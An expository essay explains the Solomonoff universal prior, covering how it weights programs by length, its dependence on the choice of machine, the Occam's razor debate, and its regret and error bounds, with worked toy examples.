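# The Solomonoff universal prior and what it would predict with unlimited computation

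## What is sequence prediction, and what does a prior do in it?

The Solomonoff universal prior is a mathematical rule that gives a probability to every possible sequence of symbols. Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher in induction and early artificial intelligence, published it in 1964, and the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form around 1970. The rule treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can calculate it exactly, so it serves as an ideal of how a predictor with unlimited computation might learn from any data. Strong theorems support it as a method of prediction, but it may have an odd flaw. Some programs compute whole universes with inhabitants, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that those inhabitants could have the means and motive to tamper with the predictions.

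### The prediction task

In sequence prediction, a predictor receives a stream of bits one at a time and, before each bit, gives the probability that it will be a 1. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) formally defines a predictor as a function whose only input is a finite string of bits and whose output is a probability distribution over the two possible next bits. After 01010101, a sensible predictor gives a high probability to 0, but the function must also return a distribution for strings that look like pure noise.

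Many kinds of prediction problem fit this format. Computers already store text as bits, so predicting the next letter means predicting the next few bits. A camera turns each frame into a list of brightness values, which form one long string when written in binary one after another. An experiment can be recorded as the settings of the apparatus, then the result, then the next settings, and so on, so predicting a result means predicting the bits that follow the latest settings. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) treat classification the same way in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. They list items, each followed by its label, and end with an unlabeled item, so that predicting the next symbol means predicting that item's label.

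Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, claimed that "almost all, if not all" problems of induction can be written as sequence prediction. Hutter, in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, later claimed that all of them can. Sterkenburg is more cautious and says this generality depends on how far other learning problems can be coded as binary sequences. Writing a problem in this form doesn't make it easier to solve. For example, writing out a century of share prices as bits doesn't make the market predictable. The predictor is also passive, so someone who must choose which experiment to run next needs a rule for making decisions as well.

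### Bayes' rule and the first weights

For this purpose a hypothesis is anything that gives a probability for the next bit, given the bits so far. A Bayesian predictor holds many hypotheses at once, each with a weight, and the weights sum to one. Its forecast is the weighted average of their forecasts, which is why the literature calls it a mixture. When the next bit arrives, Bayes' rule changes the weights:

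new weight = old weight × probability the hypothesis gave to the bit that arrived ÷ the mixture's probability for that bit

The division only makes the weights sum to one again. All the learning happens in the multiplication, which raises the weight of hypotheses that gave the observed bit a high probability relative to those that gave it a low one.

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed. The fair-coin hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss, and the two-headed hypothesis gives it a probability of 1. One person starts with equal weights on the two hypotheses. Another thinks two-headed coins are rare and gives the two-headed hypothesis a starting weight of 1 in 1,000. They see the same run of heads, apply the same rule correctly, and forecast the next toss as follows.

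| Heads in a row so far | Chance of heads next, from equal weights | Chance of heads next, from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50.05% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 99.95% | 75.3% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 99.95% |

After five heads the first person is nearly certain of a sixth, while the second still regards the toss as close to even. Neither has made a mistake. By twenty heads the gap has almost closed, and Rathmanner and Hutter stress this side of the matter: so long as no hypothesis starts at zero, enough data washes out the influence of the starting weights on the forecasts. But "enough" depends on the weights themselves. Someone who starts with a small enough weight on the two-headed coin can sit through any given number of heads and remain unmoved. (A single tail, on the other hand, takes the two-headed hypothesis to zero at once, and multiplication never brings a weight back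 from zero.)

Philosophers call the choice of these first weights the problem of the priors. Bayes' rule turns old weights into new ones, so it cannot supply the ones it starts from, and neither can the data. The problem is worse when hypotheses agree about everything seen so far. Suppose that under a third hypothesis, the coin lands heads for the first 1,000 tosses and tails from then on. After twenty heads, this hypothesis has done exactly as well as the two-headed one. Bayes' rule has multiplied both weights by the same numbers, so their ratio is the same as before the first toss. Any preference for the two-headed hypothesis over this one therefore comes from the prior. In an everyday example from Rathmanner and Hutter, a watch shows one o'clock. This fits the hypothesis that it is one o'clock just as well as the hypothesis that it is three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow.

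A prior also cannot treat all hypotheses alike. There are infinitely many of them, since there is a switching hypothesis for toss 1,000, another for toss 1,001, and so on. If each had the same positive weight, the total would be infinite, so some must get less weight than others.

On the view that Sterkenburg describes as the Bayesian establishment's, there is no prior that everyone must use. Rationality requires a person's probabilities to be coherent and to follow Bayes' rule when data arrive. The prior expresses assumptions about the world, and every prior suits some circumstances and fails in others. Similarly, according to the "no free lunch" results in machine learning, every learning algorithm must have some bias that helps it on some problems and hurts it on others. Solomonoff's proposal is meant to be an exception, and much of the argument over it is about whether it is one.

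### Counting in bits

The weights soon become too small to write comfortably as fractions, so researchers count them in bits. A weight of n bits is 2^(-n), the chance that n tosses of a fair coin all match a pattern chosen in advance, so more bits means less weight. Ten bits is 1 in 1,024, or about 1 in 1,000. Twenty bits is about 1 in a million, and 30 is about 1 in a billion. Multiplying probabilities adds their bits, so a hypothesis that needs a 1-in-1,000 assumption and a separate 1-in-a-million assumption has a weight of about 30 bits.

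Evidence can be measured in bits too. Each head in the coin example is twice as probable if the coin is two-headed as it is if the coin is fair, so each head adds one bit of evidence for the two-headed coin. The sceptic's prior of 1 in 1,000 put that hypothesis about 10 bits behind, so ten heads made the two hypotheses about equally probable. The forecast for the next head was therefore 75%, halfway between the fair coin's 50% and the two-headed coin's 100%.

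Evidence for the true hypothesis accumulates more slowly when the source is noisier. Suppose the true hypothesis is that the coin lands heads with probability 3/4, and the alternative is that it is fair. Each head raises the log odds of the true hypothesis by 0.58 bits and each tail lowers them by one bit, for an average gain of about 0.19 bits a toss. At that rate, it takes roughly 53 tosses to make up the same 10 bits.

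This arithmetic explains why a hypothesis can start with a very small weight and still end up with the largest. A small greyscale photograph, 100 pixels by 100 with eight bits for each pixel, contains 80,000 bits. A hypothesis that treats every bit as a fair coin toss gives the picture a probability of 2^(-80,000). If another hypothesis starts with 2^(-1,000) times as much weight but predicts every bit with certainty, it ends with 2^(79,000) times as much weight as the coin-toss hypothesis.

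### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's answer to the problem of the priors starts by treating every program a computer can run as a hypothesis about a bit stream. For example, one program prints 0 forever, and another prints ten zeros and then ones forever. Both fit a run of ten zeros, but in most programming languages the second takes more code because it has to contain a counter. Once somebody has fixed the language, the length of the code measures simplicity without human judgement about each case. A program can also compute probabilities instead of printing definite bits, so the hypotheses include random sources like the biased coin.

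Fixing the language means choosing a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, including programs written for other machines. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, explain that for every machine T there is a finite string of bits, a translator, that makes the universal machine behave as T would when placed in front of any program for T. If the translator is 200 bits long, the universal machine can do anything T does with an n-bit program by using n + 200 bits. The length of the shortest program for any data therefore differs between two universal machines by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data grow. Each choice of machine gives a slightly different universal prior, though the fixed number can be large. Sterkenburg points out that for any particular sequence, one can pick two machines that give it complexities differing by as much as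 one likes.

The next step is to give a program of n bits a weight of 2^(-n), so that each extra bit halves the weight. If every string of bits counts as a program, these weights add up to more than one, the most a prior allows. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so the strings of each length have a total weight of one, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Gács and Vitányi relate that Solomonoff first dealt with this by adding a factor that made the weights of longer strings a little smaller.

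The fix is to require that programs be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly one, so no fifth program can be added. For example, adding 11 would break the rule because 110 begins with it. The weights of any prefix-free set add up to at most one. If we choose each bit of a program by tossing a fair coin, the chance that the tosses begin with a given program of n bits is 2^(-n), which is that program's weight. Since no program begins another, the tosses can begin with at most one of them, and the chances of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than one. This result is called Kraft's inequality. The total may be less than one, because the tosses may never complete a valid program.

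The drawback is that each program must mark its own end. A crude way is to put n ones and a zero in front of a program of n bits, so that the machine can determine how many bits to read. The total length is then 2n + 1 bits. More efficient headers add far fewer bits.

### From Dartmouth to AIXI

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago and attended lectures there by Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who hoped to derive probabilities from logic alone. In 1956 he spent the summer at the Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Gács and Vitányi recount a conversation there with John McCarthy, one of the organisers, that contained most of the idea behind the universal prior but did not develop it. McCarthy had suggested that every mathematical problem amounts to finding the input that makes a given machine produce a given output. Solomonoff offered predicting how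 a sequence continues from its start as an exception. McCarthy wondered whether, if they found a machine that had produced the start and then kept going, its continuation would be a reasonable guess.

Solomonoff wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning. He presented it in a 1960 report, which used a passage of English and a long mathematical derivation as examples of a sequence, and then in a two-part paper in 1964. He acknowledged in the abstract of the first part that "few rigorous results are presented". The work apparently drew little notice until 1968, when the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who had independently reached the same measure of complexity, began citing it. Kolmogorov's student Levin developed the rigorous version. According to Gács and Vitányi, Levin found Solomonoff's informal style hard to digest, and he built his own framework because he wanted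 to study complexity and randomness rather than repair Solomonoff's theory.

The prior later became an ideal model of an artificial predictor. In 2000, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined it with decision theory to define an agent, later named AIXI. The agent uses a version of the universal prior to predict the results of its possible actions, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter argued that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and said its major drawback is that it is uncomputable.

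More recently, researchers have used the prior to try to explain why large language models work. Developers train these models to minimise log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) explains that if the training sequences come from many sources, a model with the lowest possible average loss behaves exactly like a Bayesian mixture over those sources, weighted by how often each occurs. If the mixture instead covers all computable sources, with weights based on program length, it becomes Solomonoff's predictor. Real networks only come close to the lowest loss, and Li and Teng prove that a model can be close on average and still make large errors on rare sources. In the worst case, the extra error grows in proportion to one over the source's weight, so for a source with a weight of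 2^-20 (20 bits), a small shortfall in training can be multiplied about a millionfold.

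## How does the universal prior turn program length into probability?

The universal prior gives each finite bit string x a probability M(x), the chance that a universal machine's output begins with x when fair coin tosses supply its program. The tosses are more likely to produce a particular short program than a particular long one, so strings with short programs get high probabilities.

### Coin tosses on a tape

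*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) uses the now-standard machine, which has three tapes. The input tape is read-only and the output tape is write-only, and the machine moves along both in one direction. The third is a work tape that serves as memory, which the machine can move along in both directions, read and overwrite. Since the machine can't go back along the output tape, it never erases a bit it has printed, and further input can only lengthen the output. The machine doesn't have to stop, so a program that prints 0s forever is valid and counts towards the probability of every string of 0s.

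Now put the result of a coin toss in each cell of the input tape. The machine reads as many cells as it needs and prints as it goes. To find the chance that its output begins with x, we add up the chances of all the inputs that lead to x, without counting any of them twice. Suppose the input 010 is enough to make the machine print x. Then 0100, 0101 and every longer input that starts with 010 also print x, but the probability of 010 already includes them. The sum therefore runs only over minimal programs, which no longer print x if we cut bits off the end:

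M(x) = the sum of 2^(-length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so Kraft's inequality keeps the sum at or below one.

Prediction is then ordinary conditional probability. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is b is

M(xb) ÷ M(x)

where xb means x followed by b. The division discards every program whose output has departed from the data and compares the weights of the rest.

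A program on this machine can leave some of its output to chance. For example, a short piece of code can tell the machine to copy the rest of the input tape, which holds coin tosses, to the output. The output is then a fair-coin sequence, and each further bit of data requires one more bit of program. Other code can convert fair tosses into biased ones. The machine therefore covers probabilistic hypotheses as well as deterministic ones, even though it has no randomness of its own.

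Rathmanner and Hutter derive the same formula differently. They assume that some program of at most L bits governs the world, and they give every L-bit string the same weight. If L is 20, there are 1,048,576 strings. A 3-bit program that ignores whatever follows it accounts for 131,072 of them, because the other 17 bits can be anything. A 9-bit program accounts for only 2,048, so the shorter program gets 64 times the weight. Letting L grow without limit gives M(x).

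### A toy machine with three programs

Suppose that only three programs on some machine print anything.

| Program | Output | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0s forever | 3 bits | 64/512 |
| B | 010101… forever | 5 bits | 16/512 |
| C | six 0s, then 1s forever | 9 bits | 1/512 |

All three outputs begin with 0, so M(0) is 81/512. Only A and C print a second 0, so M(00) is 65/512. After a single 0, the probability that the next bit is 0 is 65/81, or about 80%. B accounts for the other 20%. If the second bit is 0, B is ruled out, and A and C print the same bits through the sixth. They differ on the seventh bit, and after 000000 the probability of another 0 is 64/65, or about 98.5%.

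Programs A and C both predict all six zeros perfectly, so the odds between them stay at the initial 64 to 1, which comes entirely from the six-bit difference in length. Bayes' rule alone gave no reason to prefer a coin that always lands heads to one that switches after 1,000 tosses, but the universal prior sets specific odds in cases like this. If a 1 does arrive, A is ruled out and C gets all the weight, despite starting with very little.

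On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs contribute to the forecast, and it never reaches certainty. Some programs switch after seven zeros, some after eight, and so on. Switching after n zeros adds roughly as many bits to a program as it takes to specify n, so a switch after exactly a million zeros is more probable than one after a nearby number with no short description.

### Why probability leaks

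The weights in the table add up to 81/512. The remaining 431/512 is the chance that the tosses don't begin with any working program, in which case the machine prints nothing. Probability can also be lost after the machine has started printing. Suppose a fourth program, D, is 4 bits long and prints a single 0 and then nothing more. Its weight is 32/512, which raises M(0) to 113/512 but leaves M(00) and M(01) at 65/512 and 16/512. After a 0, the formula now gives 58% to another 0 and 14% to a 1. The other 28% is D's share, which goes to neither because D prints nothing after its first 0.

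A semimeasure is a probability assignment that may lose some of its total in this way. M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x) but not greater, whereas the two are equal for a true probability measure.

Every universal machine has this leak. Wood and colleagues prove that the share lost after a string x of n bits is at least a constant times 2^(-K(n)), where K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of n, the length of the shortest program that produces n. Their proof uses a short piece of code that makes the machine run the program that follows and stop once it has printed n bits. Putting this code and the shortest program for n in front of any program for x gives a new program that prints x and nothing else. Each new program is longer than the original by only K(n) plus a fixed number of bits, so together the new programs hold at least that share of the weight.

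Levin's framework includes hypotheses whose programs may stop producing output, because no computer can produce a complete list of the hypotheses that remain when these are excluded. A computer can list the full class, which includes M itself. M is also lower semicomputable, which means that a computer can approximate it from below. It runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(-length) whenever it finds a new minimal program that prints x. The running total never decreases and converges to M(x), though nobody can tell how close it is.

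It is less clear whether the lost probability means anything. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* likens it to the possibility that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that any problem can be written as bit prediction. He asks why, if that claim is right, the end of the universe should not be written into the bits as well. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device for getting a class of hypotheses that contains its own mixture.

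Solomonoff also described a repair called normalisation, which at each step divides M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum instead of by M(x). In the toy example with D, this brings the probability of a second 0 back to 65/81, and D no longer affects the forecast. The result is a proper probability measure, but no computer can approach it from below. As a computer finds more programs, its estimates may rise or fall, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, though they still converge.

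### The same prior as a mixture

The universal prior has a second definition that mentions neither coins nor tapes. Take every lower semicomputable semimeasure, a list that includes every rule by which a computer could assign probabilities to the next bit. Call them ν₁, ν₂ and so on, give each a positive weight w, and average:

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

This is a Bayesian mixture over all the hypotheses on the list.

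The coin-toss definition becomes this one if we group programs by how they begin. A universal machine first reads a code for some machine T and then behaves as T would. The probabilities of all programs that start with the code for T share a factor of 2^(-length of that code). Together, these programs contribute that factor times the probability that T prints x when coin tosses supply its input. The second probability is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some machine in this way. So M is a mixture of these semimeasures, each weighted by 2^(-length of its machine's code).

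Earlier researchers knew that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues show that the definitions produce exactly the same set of priors (setting aside the empty string). For any mixture whose weights a computer can approach from below, they construct a universal machine whose M equals that mixture, so choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing the weights.

Sterkenburg presents this as part of a representation theorem that also covers biased coins. Suppose each toss gives a 1 with probability 9/10. Ten 1s in a row then have a probability of 35%, and three 0s in a row 0.1%, so a 10-bit program can outweigh a 3-bit one. But feeding such tosses to all the suitable universal machines yields the same set of priors as a fair coin does. The coin can have almost any computable bias or pattern, as long as no single infinite sequence of tosses has positive probability.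 The link between a program's weight and its length therefore comes from one way of defining these priors, which will matter for the claim about simplicity.

A hypothesis that many different codes produce can be weighted in more than one way. Rathmanner and Hutter count only the shortest code, which gives a weight of 2^(-K). *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* adds up the weights of all the codes, so a hypothesis also benefits from having many equivalent formulations, as a physical theory might if it works in any coordinate system. It argues that these weights follow directly from the coin tosses, but concedes that a computer probably can't approach them from below and that changing the machine can alter them by more than a constant factor.

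### How much depends on the machine

Switching from one universal machine to another changes M by at most a constant factor. If a t-bit translator lets machine A run machine B's programs, A's prior gives every string at least 2^(-t) times the probability that B's prior gives it. A second translator, which lets B run A's programs, sets a limit in the other direction, so the ratio of the two priors stays between two fixed positive numbers for every string, however long. This result is the invariance theorem.

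The fixed numbers can be extreme. With a translator of 200 bits, which is only 25 bytes of code, one prior can give a string about 10^60 times the probability the other does. The weights of individual hypotheses may change even more. According to a bound that Li and Teng derive, if the complexity of every hypothesis differs by at most c bits between two machines, switching machines can multiply a hypothesis's weight by as much as 4^c.

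In the toy example, C might have the 3-bit program and A the 9-bit one on another machine. After six zeros, the probability of a seventh would then be 1/65 instead of 64/65. One more zero would correct this, but a more contrived machine could delay the correction for as long as its designer chose. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a result that, for any length fixed in advance, the choice of machine can distribute probability arbitrarily over strings of that length.

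The order in which we choose the machines and the data matters, because the limit on how far two machines can disagree is fixed only once we have chosen the machines. Even then, Sterkenburg points out that their forecasts never converge to each other on some sequences. A few hundred bits is very little compared with a long data stream, but it can decide between two hypotheses that have predicted the whole stream equally well.

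Rathmanner and Hutter respond that the troublesome machines are unnatural. Someone could design a programming language in which the variable j already holds a particular long, random string, so that "print j" is a short program for it. But if that program were compiled to ordinary assembly code, the code would contain the full string. They suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. They admit that no such agreement exists, and that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular. I think this rules out machines that nobody would have chosen anyway, but leaves open the choice among reasonable ones.

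Averaging over machines doesn't remove the problem, because it replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights on machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, puts a prior over all universal machines to model learning from a dataset, and proves that the resulting mixture is always the universal prior of some single machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts a claim as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. By that standard, the toy example yields no prediction about the seventh bit.

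### Does the prior formalise Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) describes Kolmogorov complexity as a "universal objective measure" of complexity, which lets researchers quantify the razor. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and say that the universal prior justifies the razor, because their derivation starts by treating all programs equally and ends by favouring short ones.

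Program length mostly works as a definition of simplicity once someone has chosen a machine. The prior probability of a string x, M(x), is never less than 2^(-length of the shortest program for x), so a string with a short program always gets a high probability. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the shortest program dominates the sum that defines M(x). That is only approximately true because, as Sterkenburg notes, M(x) and the shortest program's weight don't agree even up to a constant factor.

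The justification is weaker, because treating all programs equally on one machine means treating them unequally on another, and the argument gives no reason to start with either machine. It is also too easy for a prior to favour simplicity in this sense, since any prior does so relative to a code that assigns short descriptions to whatever the prior makes probable, and we can always design such a code.

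Sterkenburg's main objection is that the predictor's chief guarantee comes from covering every hypothesis, and he doesn't see what Occam's razor adds. The guarantee is that when a computable process generates the data, the predictor's forecasts converge with probability one to the true probabilities. The proof relies on dominance: for every hypothesis ν on the list, there is a positive constant c such that M(x) is at least c times ν(x) for every x. Any mixture with positive weights has this property, because it is a sum that includes each hypothesis multiplied by its weight.

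A prior can give every string a nonzero probability and still not cover every hypothesis. Young's example is a machine that copies its input to its output. It can print any string, so no string has probability zero. But it gives a run of n zeros a probability of 2^(-n), so even after a thousand zeros it gives a 50% probability that the next bit is zero. The resulting prior doesn't dominate the hypothesis that the data are all zeros, so it never learns that hypothesis.

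The toy example illustrates Sterkenburg's point. If we swap the weights of A and C and the data really are all zeros, the predictor makes one very bad forecast, at the seventh bit, and is right from then on. Favouring the simpler program prevented that mistake, but the predictor would have learned the truth either way. A defender could fairly reply that the timing matters a great deal, because with infinitely many hypotheses, a predictor with bad weights may make bad forecasts for longer than anyone could observe. I agree that the weights matter for this reason, but it doesn't show that short programs on a particular machine should get the largest ones.

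*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports evidence of a simplicity bias in a learning method that works. Small networks with random parameters computed functions with short descriptions far more often than others. The probabilities roughly tracked 2^(-complexity), with complexity measured by a standard compression algorithm. The paper points to a qualitative similarity with Solomonoff's predictor but treats the philosophical question as unsettled. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks it shows a bias towards one kind of simplicity. The result still leaves open why that bias suits real data, and he doubts that the universal prior helps to explain it.

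Ebtekar and colleagues offer the most developed reply. They accept that simplicity depends on the language, and they replace it with accessibility, meaning how easily a predictor could obtain a hypothesis given the information it already has. In their example, an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 has returned 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the task is to predict its value for 0. The rule f(x) = x gives 0. The rule f(x) = x³ - 4x² - 6x + 9, taking the remainder after division by 19, fits all three observations equally well and gives 9. In total, 19^16 functions fit, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible values for 0. The observations don't favour either rule, but we could easily have written a program that settled on the first after one observation. We could not have singled out the second before seeing all three unless we had built equivalent information into the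 program.

To make this precise, they give the universal machine an extra tape that holds everything the predictor has access to, such as software, datasets or a copy of the web. The text of *Hamlet* then costs only as many bits as it takes to say where to find it. They compare the resulting predictor with any rival by log loss:

predictor's log loss - rival's log loss ≤ information about the data in the rival's code + a constant

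The information term measures, in bits, how much more probable the data become when the machine can also read the rival's code. A rival can therefore win by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that the predictor lacked. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information from nothing.

I think this is a good answer to which language to use, since any language the predictor has access to can go on the extra tape. The constant still depends on the underlying machine, though Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can choose a machine that keeps it small. The proof also relies on dominance, as Sterkenburg's objection would lead us to expect. The result only compares the predictor with alternatives, so all of them could still predict badly. Ebtekar and colleagues say explicitly that they cannot promise accurate predictions, only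 that no realistic alternative would do substantially better. That is a reason to use the prior even if the world has no particular tendency to be simple.

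## What do the accuracy theorems promise, and what do they leave open?

Dominance limits the universal prior's total prediction error over a whole stream of data. This limit does not determine when the errors happen or how much damage they do.

### The regret bound

Suppose hypothesis i has weight w in the mixture. Dominance then holds with w as the constant, so for every string x,

M(x) ≥ w × νᵢ(x)

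Multiplying a predictor's probabilities for successive bits gives its probability for the whole string, so the mixture's total log loss on x is -log M(x), and hypothesis i's is -log νᵢ(x). Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

mixture's total log loss - hypothesis i's total log loss ≤ -log w

The difference on the left is called the regret. With logarithms to base 2, -log w is the weight of the hypothesis in bits, so the mixture's regret relative to a 1,000-bit hypothesis never exceeds 1,000 bits, even after a trillion bits of data. Sterkenburg gives this proof and emphasises that the bound holds on every sequence. The bound doesn't require assuming that hypothesis i is true or that any particular process produced the data. But it only guarantees accuracy relative to the hypotheses on the list.

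### Error bounds for computable sources

If the data form a computable sequence, some program of k bits prints them. The corresponding hypothesis gives every bit a probability of 1 and has no log loss, so the mixture's total log loss is at most k bits. To convert this into errors, let p be the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that arrived, and call 1 - p the error at that step. The error is never more than ln(1/p), which is the log loss in natural units. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, of these units, so

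total error ≤ k ln 2 + a constant

The constant depends on which universal prior we use, but not on the sequence. For k = 1,000, the total error is at most about 693 plus the constant. This limit holds even if the sequence never ends, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The predictor's total log loss is also limited, to about 1,000 bits, and it loses at least one bit whenever it gives the true bit a probability of 1/2 or less. Someone who always guesses the likelier bit will therefore guess wrong at most about 1,000 times.

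No predictor could do much better on all such sequences. There are 2^1000 sequences that consist of any 1,000 bits followed by zeros forever, and each has a program only slightly longer than 1,000 bits. Any predictor's total error on the first 1,000 bits averages 500 across these sequences, because exactly half of the sequences with the same earlier bits have 0 as the next bit. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, cites a counting argument that, more generally, most sources force errors in proportion to their complexity. He adds that no other prior with a short program for computing its weights can improve the bounds by more than a constant. This partly answers Sterkenburg's doubt about what Occam's razor adds to dominance, since weights based on program length come close to the best available guarantee. However, the constant can still allow a large difference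 between two machines.

When the source is random, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities will often give the next bit a probability well below 1. The sensible comparison is then between the predictor's forecasts and the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a k-bit program computes those probabilities,

expected total of (true probability of 0 - forecast probability of 0)² ≤ k ln √2 + a constant

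"Expected" means averaged over the sequences the source could produce, weighted by probability. Since ln √2 is about 0.347, a 1,000-bit source has a limit of about 347, leaving the constant aside. A forecast that is ten percentage points off adds 0.01 to the total, so an endless stream contains, on average, at most about 34,700 forecasts at least that far off. A particular stream can exceed the average, but Hutter reports that large excesses are very rare. With a closely related measure of error, the chance that the total exceeds its limit by 20 is less than 1 in 20,000.

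### Sources that no program can compute

Both error bounds require a computable source. Without one, the forecasts may never converge. Sterkenburg describes how to build a sequence that defeats a given predictor by adding, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. If the predictor is the universal one (in its normalised form), its loss is at least one bit at every step. No program can print this sequence, because the error bound would then keep the total loss finite.

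The regret bound still applies to this sequence. One hypothesis on the list treats every bit as a fair coin toss and loses exactly one bit per step, so the universal predictor loses at most n bits plus a constant in n steps. It also loses at least n bits. It learns nothing, but it does barely worse than the coin-toss hypothesis.

The universal predictor does much better when the data have some regularity that a computable predictor can exploit. Suppose a coin has a fixed bias that no program can compute exactly. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2). Its regret against the true bias grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses, reaching about 10 bits after a million tosses. A short program computes Laplace's rule, so the universal predictor's log loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant. Hutter generalises this by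 showing that if some computable predictor's average regret per bit goes to zero, the universal predictor's does too.

It is hard to say how often incomputable sources occur. Hutter considers them safe to ignore because an incomputable physical system would overturn the Church-Turing thesis, taken here as the claim that computers can simulate any physical process. Sterkenburg finds that assumption hard to evaluate. A world is incomputable if it contains another ideal predictor that acts on the universal prior's exact forecasts, because those forecasts are incomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a central problem for agents that predict one another. Convergence requires an agent's hypotheses to include the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth, and it is hard to specify a rich set of hypotheses that meets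 this condition. The paper uses a mathematical construction called a reflective oracle to extend the set to universes containing agents of the same kind.

### Predicting only some of the bits

Often we care about predicting only some of the bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, use the example of sorting film files into black-and-white and colour. The data alternate between films and their labels. Only the labels matter, and the rule for assigning them should be easy to learn, but Solomonoff's bound depends on the complexity of the whole source, including whatever process produces the films. If the rule takes 1,000 bits and a realistic description of the films takes a billion, the bound on the total expected squared error is about 347 million, which would allow the predictor to mislabel every film ever made.

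The regret bound doesn't solve the problem either. Consider a simpler stream, in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. One hypothesis assigns probability 1/2 to each value of an odd bit and predicts the even bit with certainty, so its log loss is one bit per pair, all from the odd bit. Suppose the universal predictor finds a pattern in the odd bits and saves a million bits of log loss there. The regret bound would then allow it to lose a million extra bits on the even bits, even though each one just repeats the bit before it.

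Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that the normalised predictor eventually learns the copies. More generally, if a computable rule sometimes predicts the next bit and is always right when it does, the predictor's errors on those bits tend to zero, however disorderly the rest of the sequence is. Normalisation matters here, although it makes no difference to most theorems. For some sequences of repeated bits, the unnormalised probability of the correct copy fails to converge to 1, because the share of probability lost to programs that stop printing doesn't shrink to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov, who define M slightly differently, think this happens for certain universal priors but not for all of them.

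The 2011 proof relied on a result from private correspondence, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov couldn't find a public version. It also didn't show how quickly the errors fall, so their own proof adds rates. For any computable pattern, the sum of the squared errors on the bits it fixes is finite, but the sum of the errors can grow without limit, though slowly. Errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on behave this way. Their squares add up to about 1.64, while their plain sum is just over 14 after a million terms and never stops growing.

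This growth occurs even when the classifier labels every input 0. The error on a label is the share of the remaining probability that goes to the wrong label. On some sequences of inputs, M has placed so little total probability that even a tiny weight on the wrong label is a noticeable share. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove the growth by treating prediction as a game. One player places weight on wrong continuations, and the other spreads probability along the tree of possible strings to keep those shares small. The first player can always find a branch on which the sum of the shares grows.

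Classification rules are easier to learn than patterns in general. For an arbitrary pattern with a k-bit program, the proven upper bound on the sum of squared errors grows like k⁴ × 2^(2k). For a classification rule that runs within a fixed time limit, it grows like k³ × (log k)⁴. At k = 1,000, ignoring unknown constants, the first bound has more than 600 digits and the second is about ten trillion. The proof leaves open whether the exponential bound for general patterns can be reduced to a polynomial one.

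They also describe a predictor that avoids the problem by taking the films as given and assigning probabilities only to the labels. Its total error on the labels is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, where k is the length of the labelling program alone. For a 1,000-bit rule, the bound is again about 693 plus the constant, whatever the films are like. The guarantees for M are weaker because M has to predict the films as well.

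### When the errors happen

A cap on the total error doesn't determine when the errors occur. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^-1000, and a rival with a weight of 2^-980 makes identical predictions until step t, when it gives the wrong bit a probability of 1. The rival has about a million times the weight of the truth, and Bayes' rule preserves this ratio until step t, however much evidence comes before. If we ignore all other hypotheses, the predictor gives the true bit at step t a probability of about one in a million. It therefore almost certainly predicts the wrong bit, and it loses 20 bits. The rival's weight then drops to zero, and the predictor is right from then on.

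The error at step t is just under 1, out of a permitted total of about 693. The calculation is the same whether t is the tenth step or the ten-billionth. A predictor can therefore be right for ten billion steps and almost certainly wrong at the next one without violating any of the theorems.

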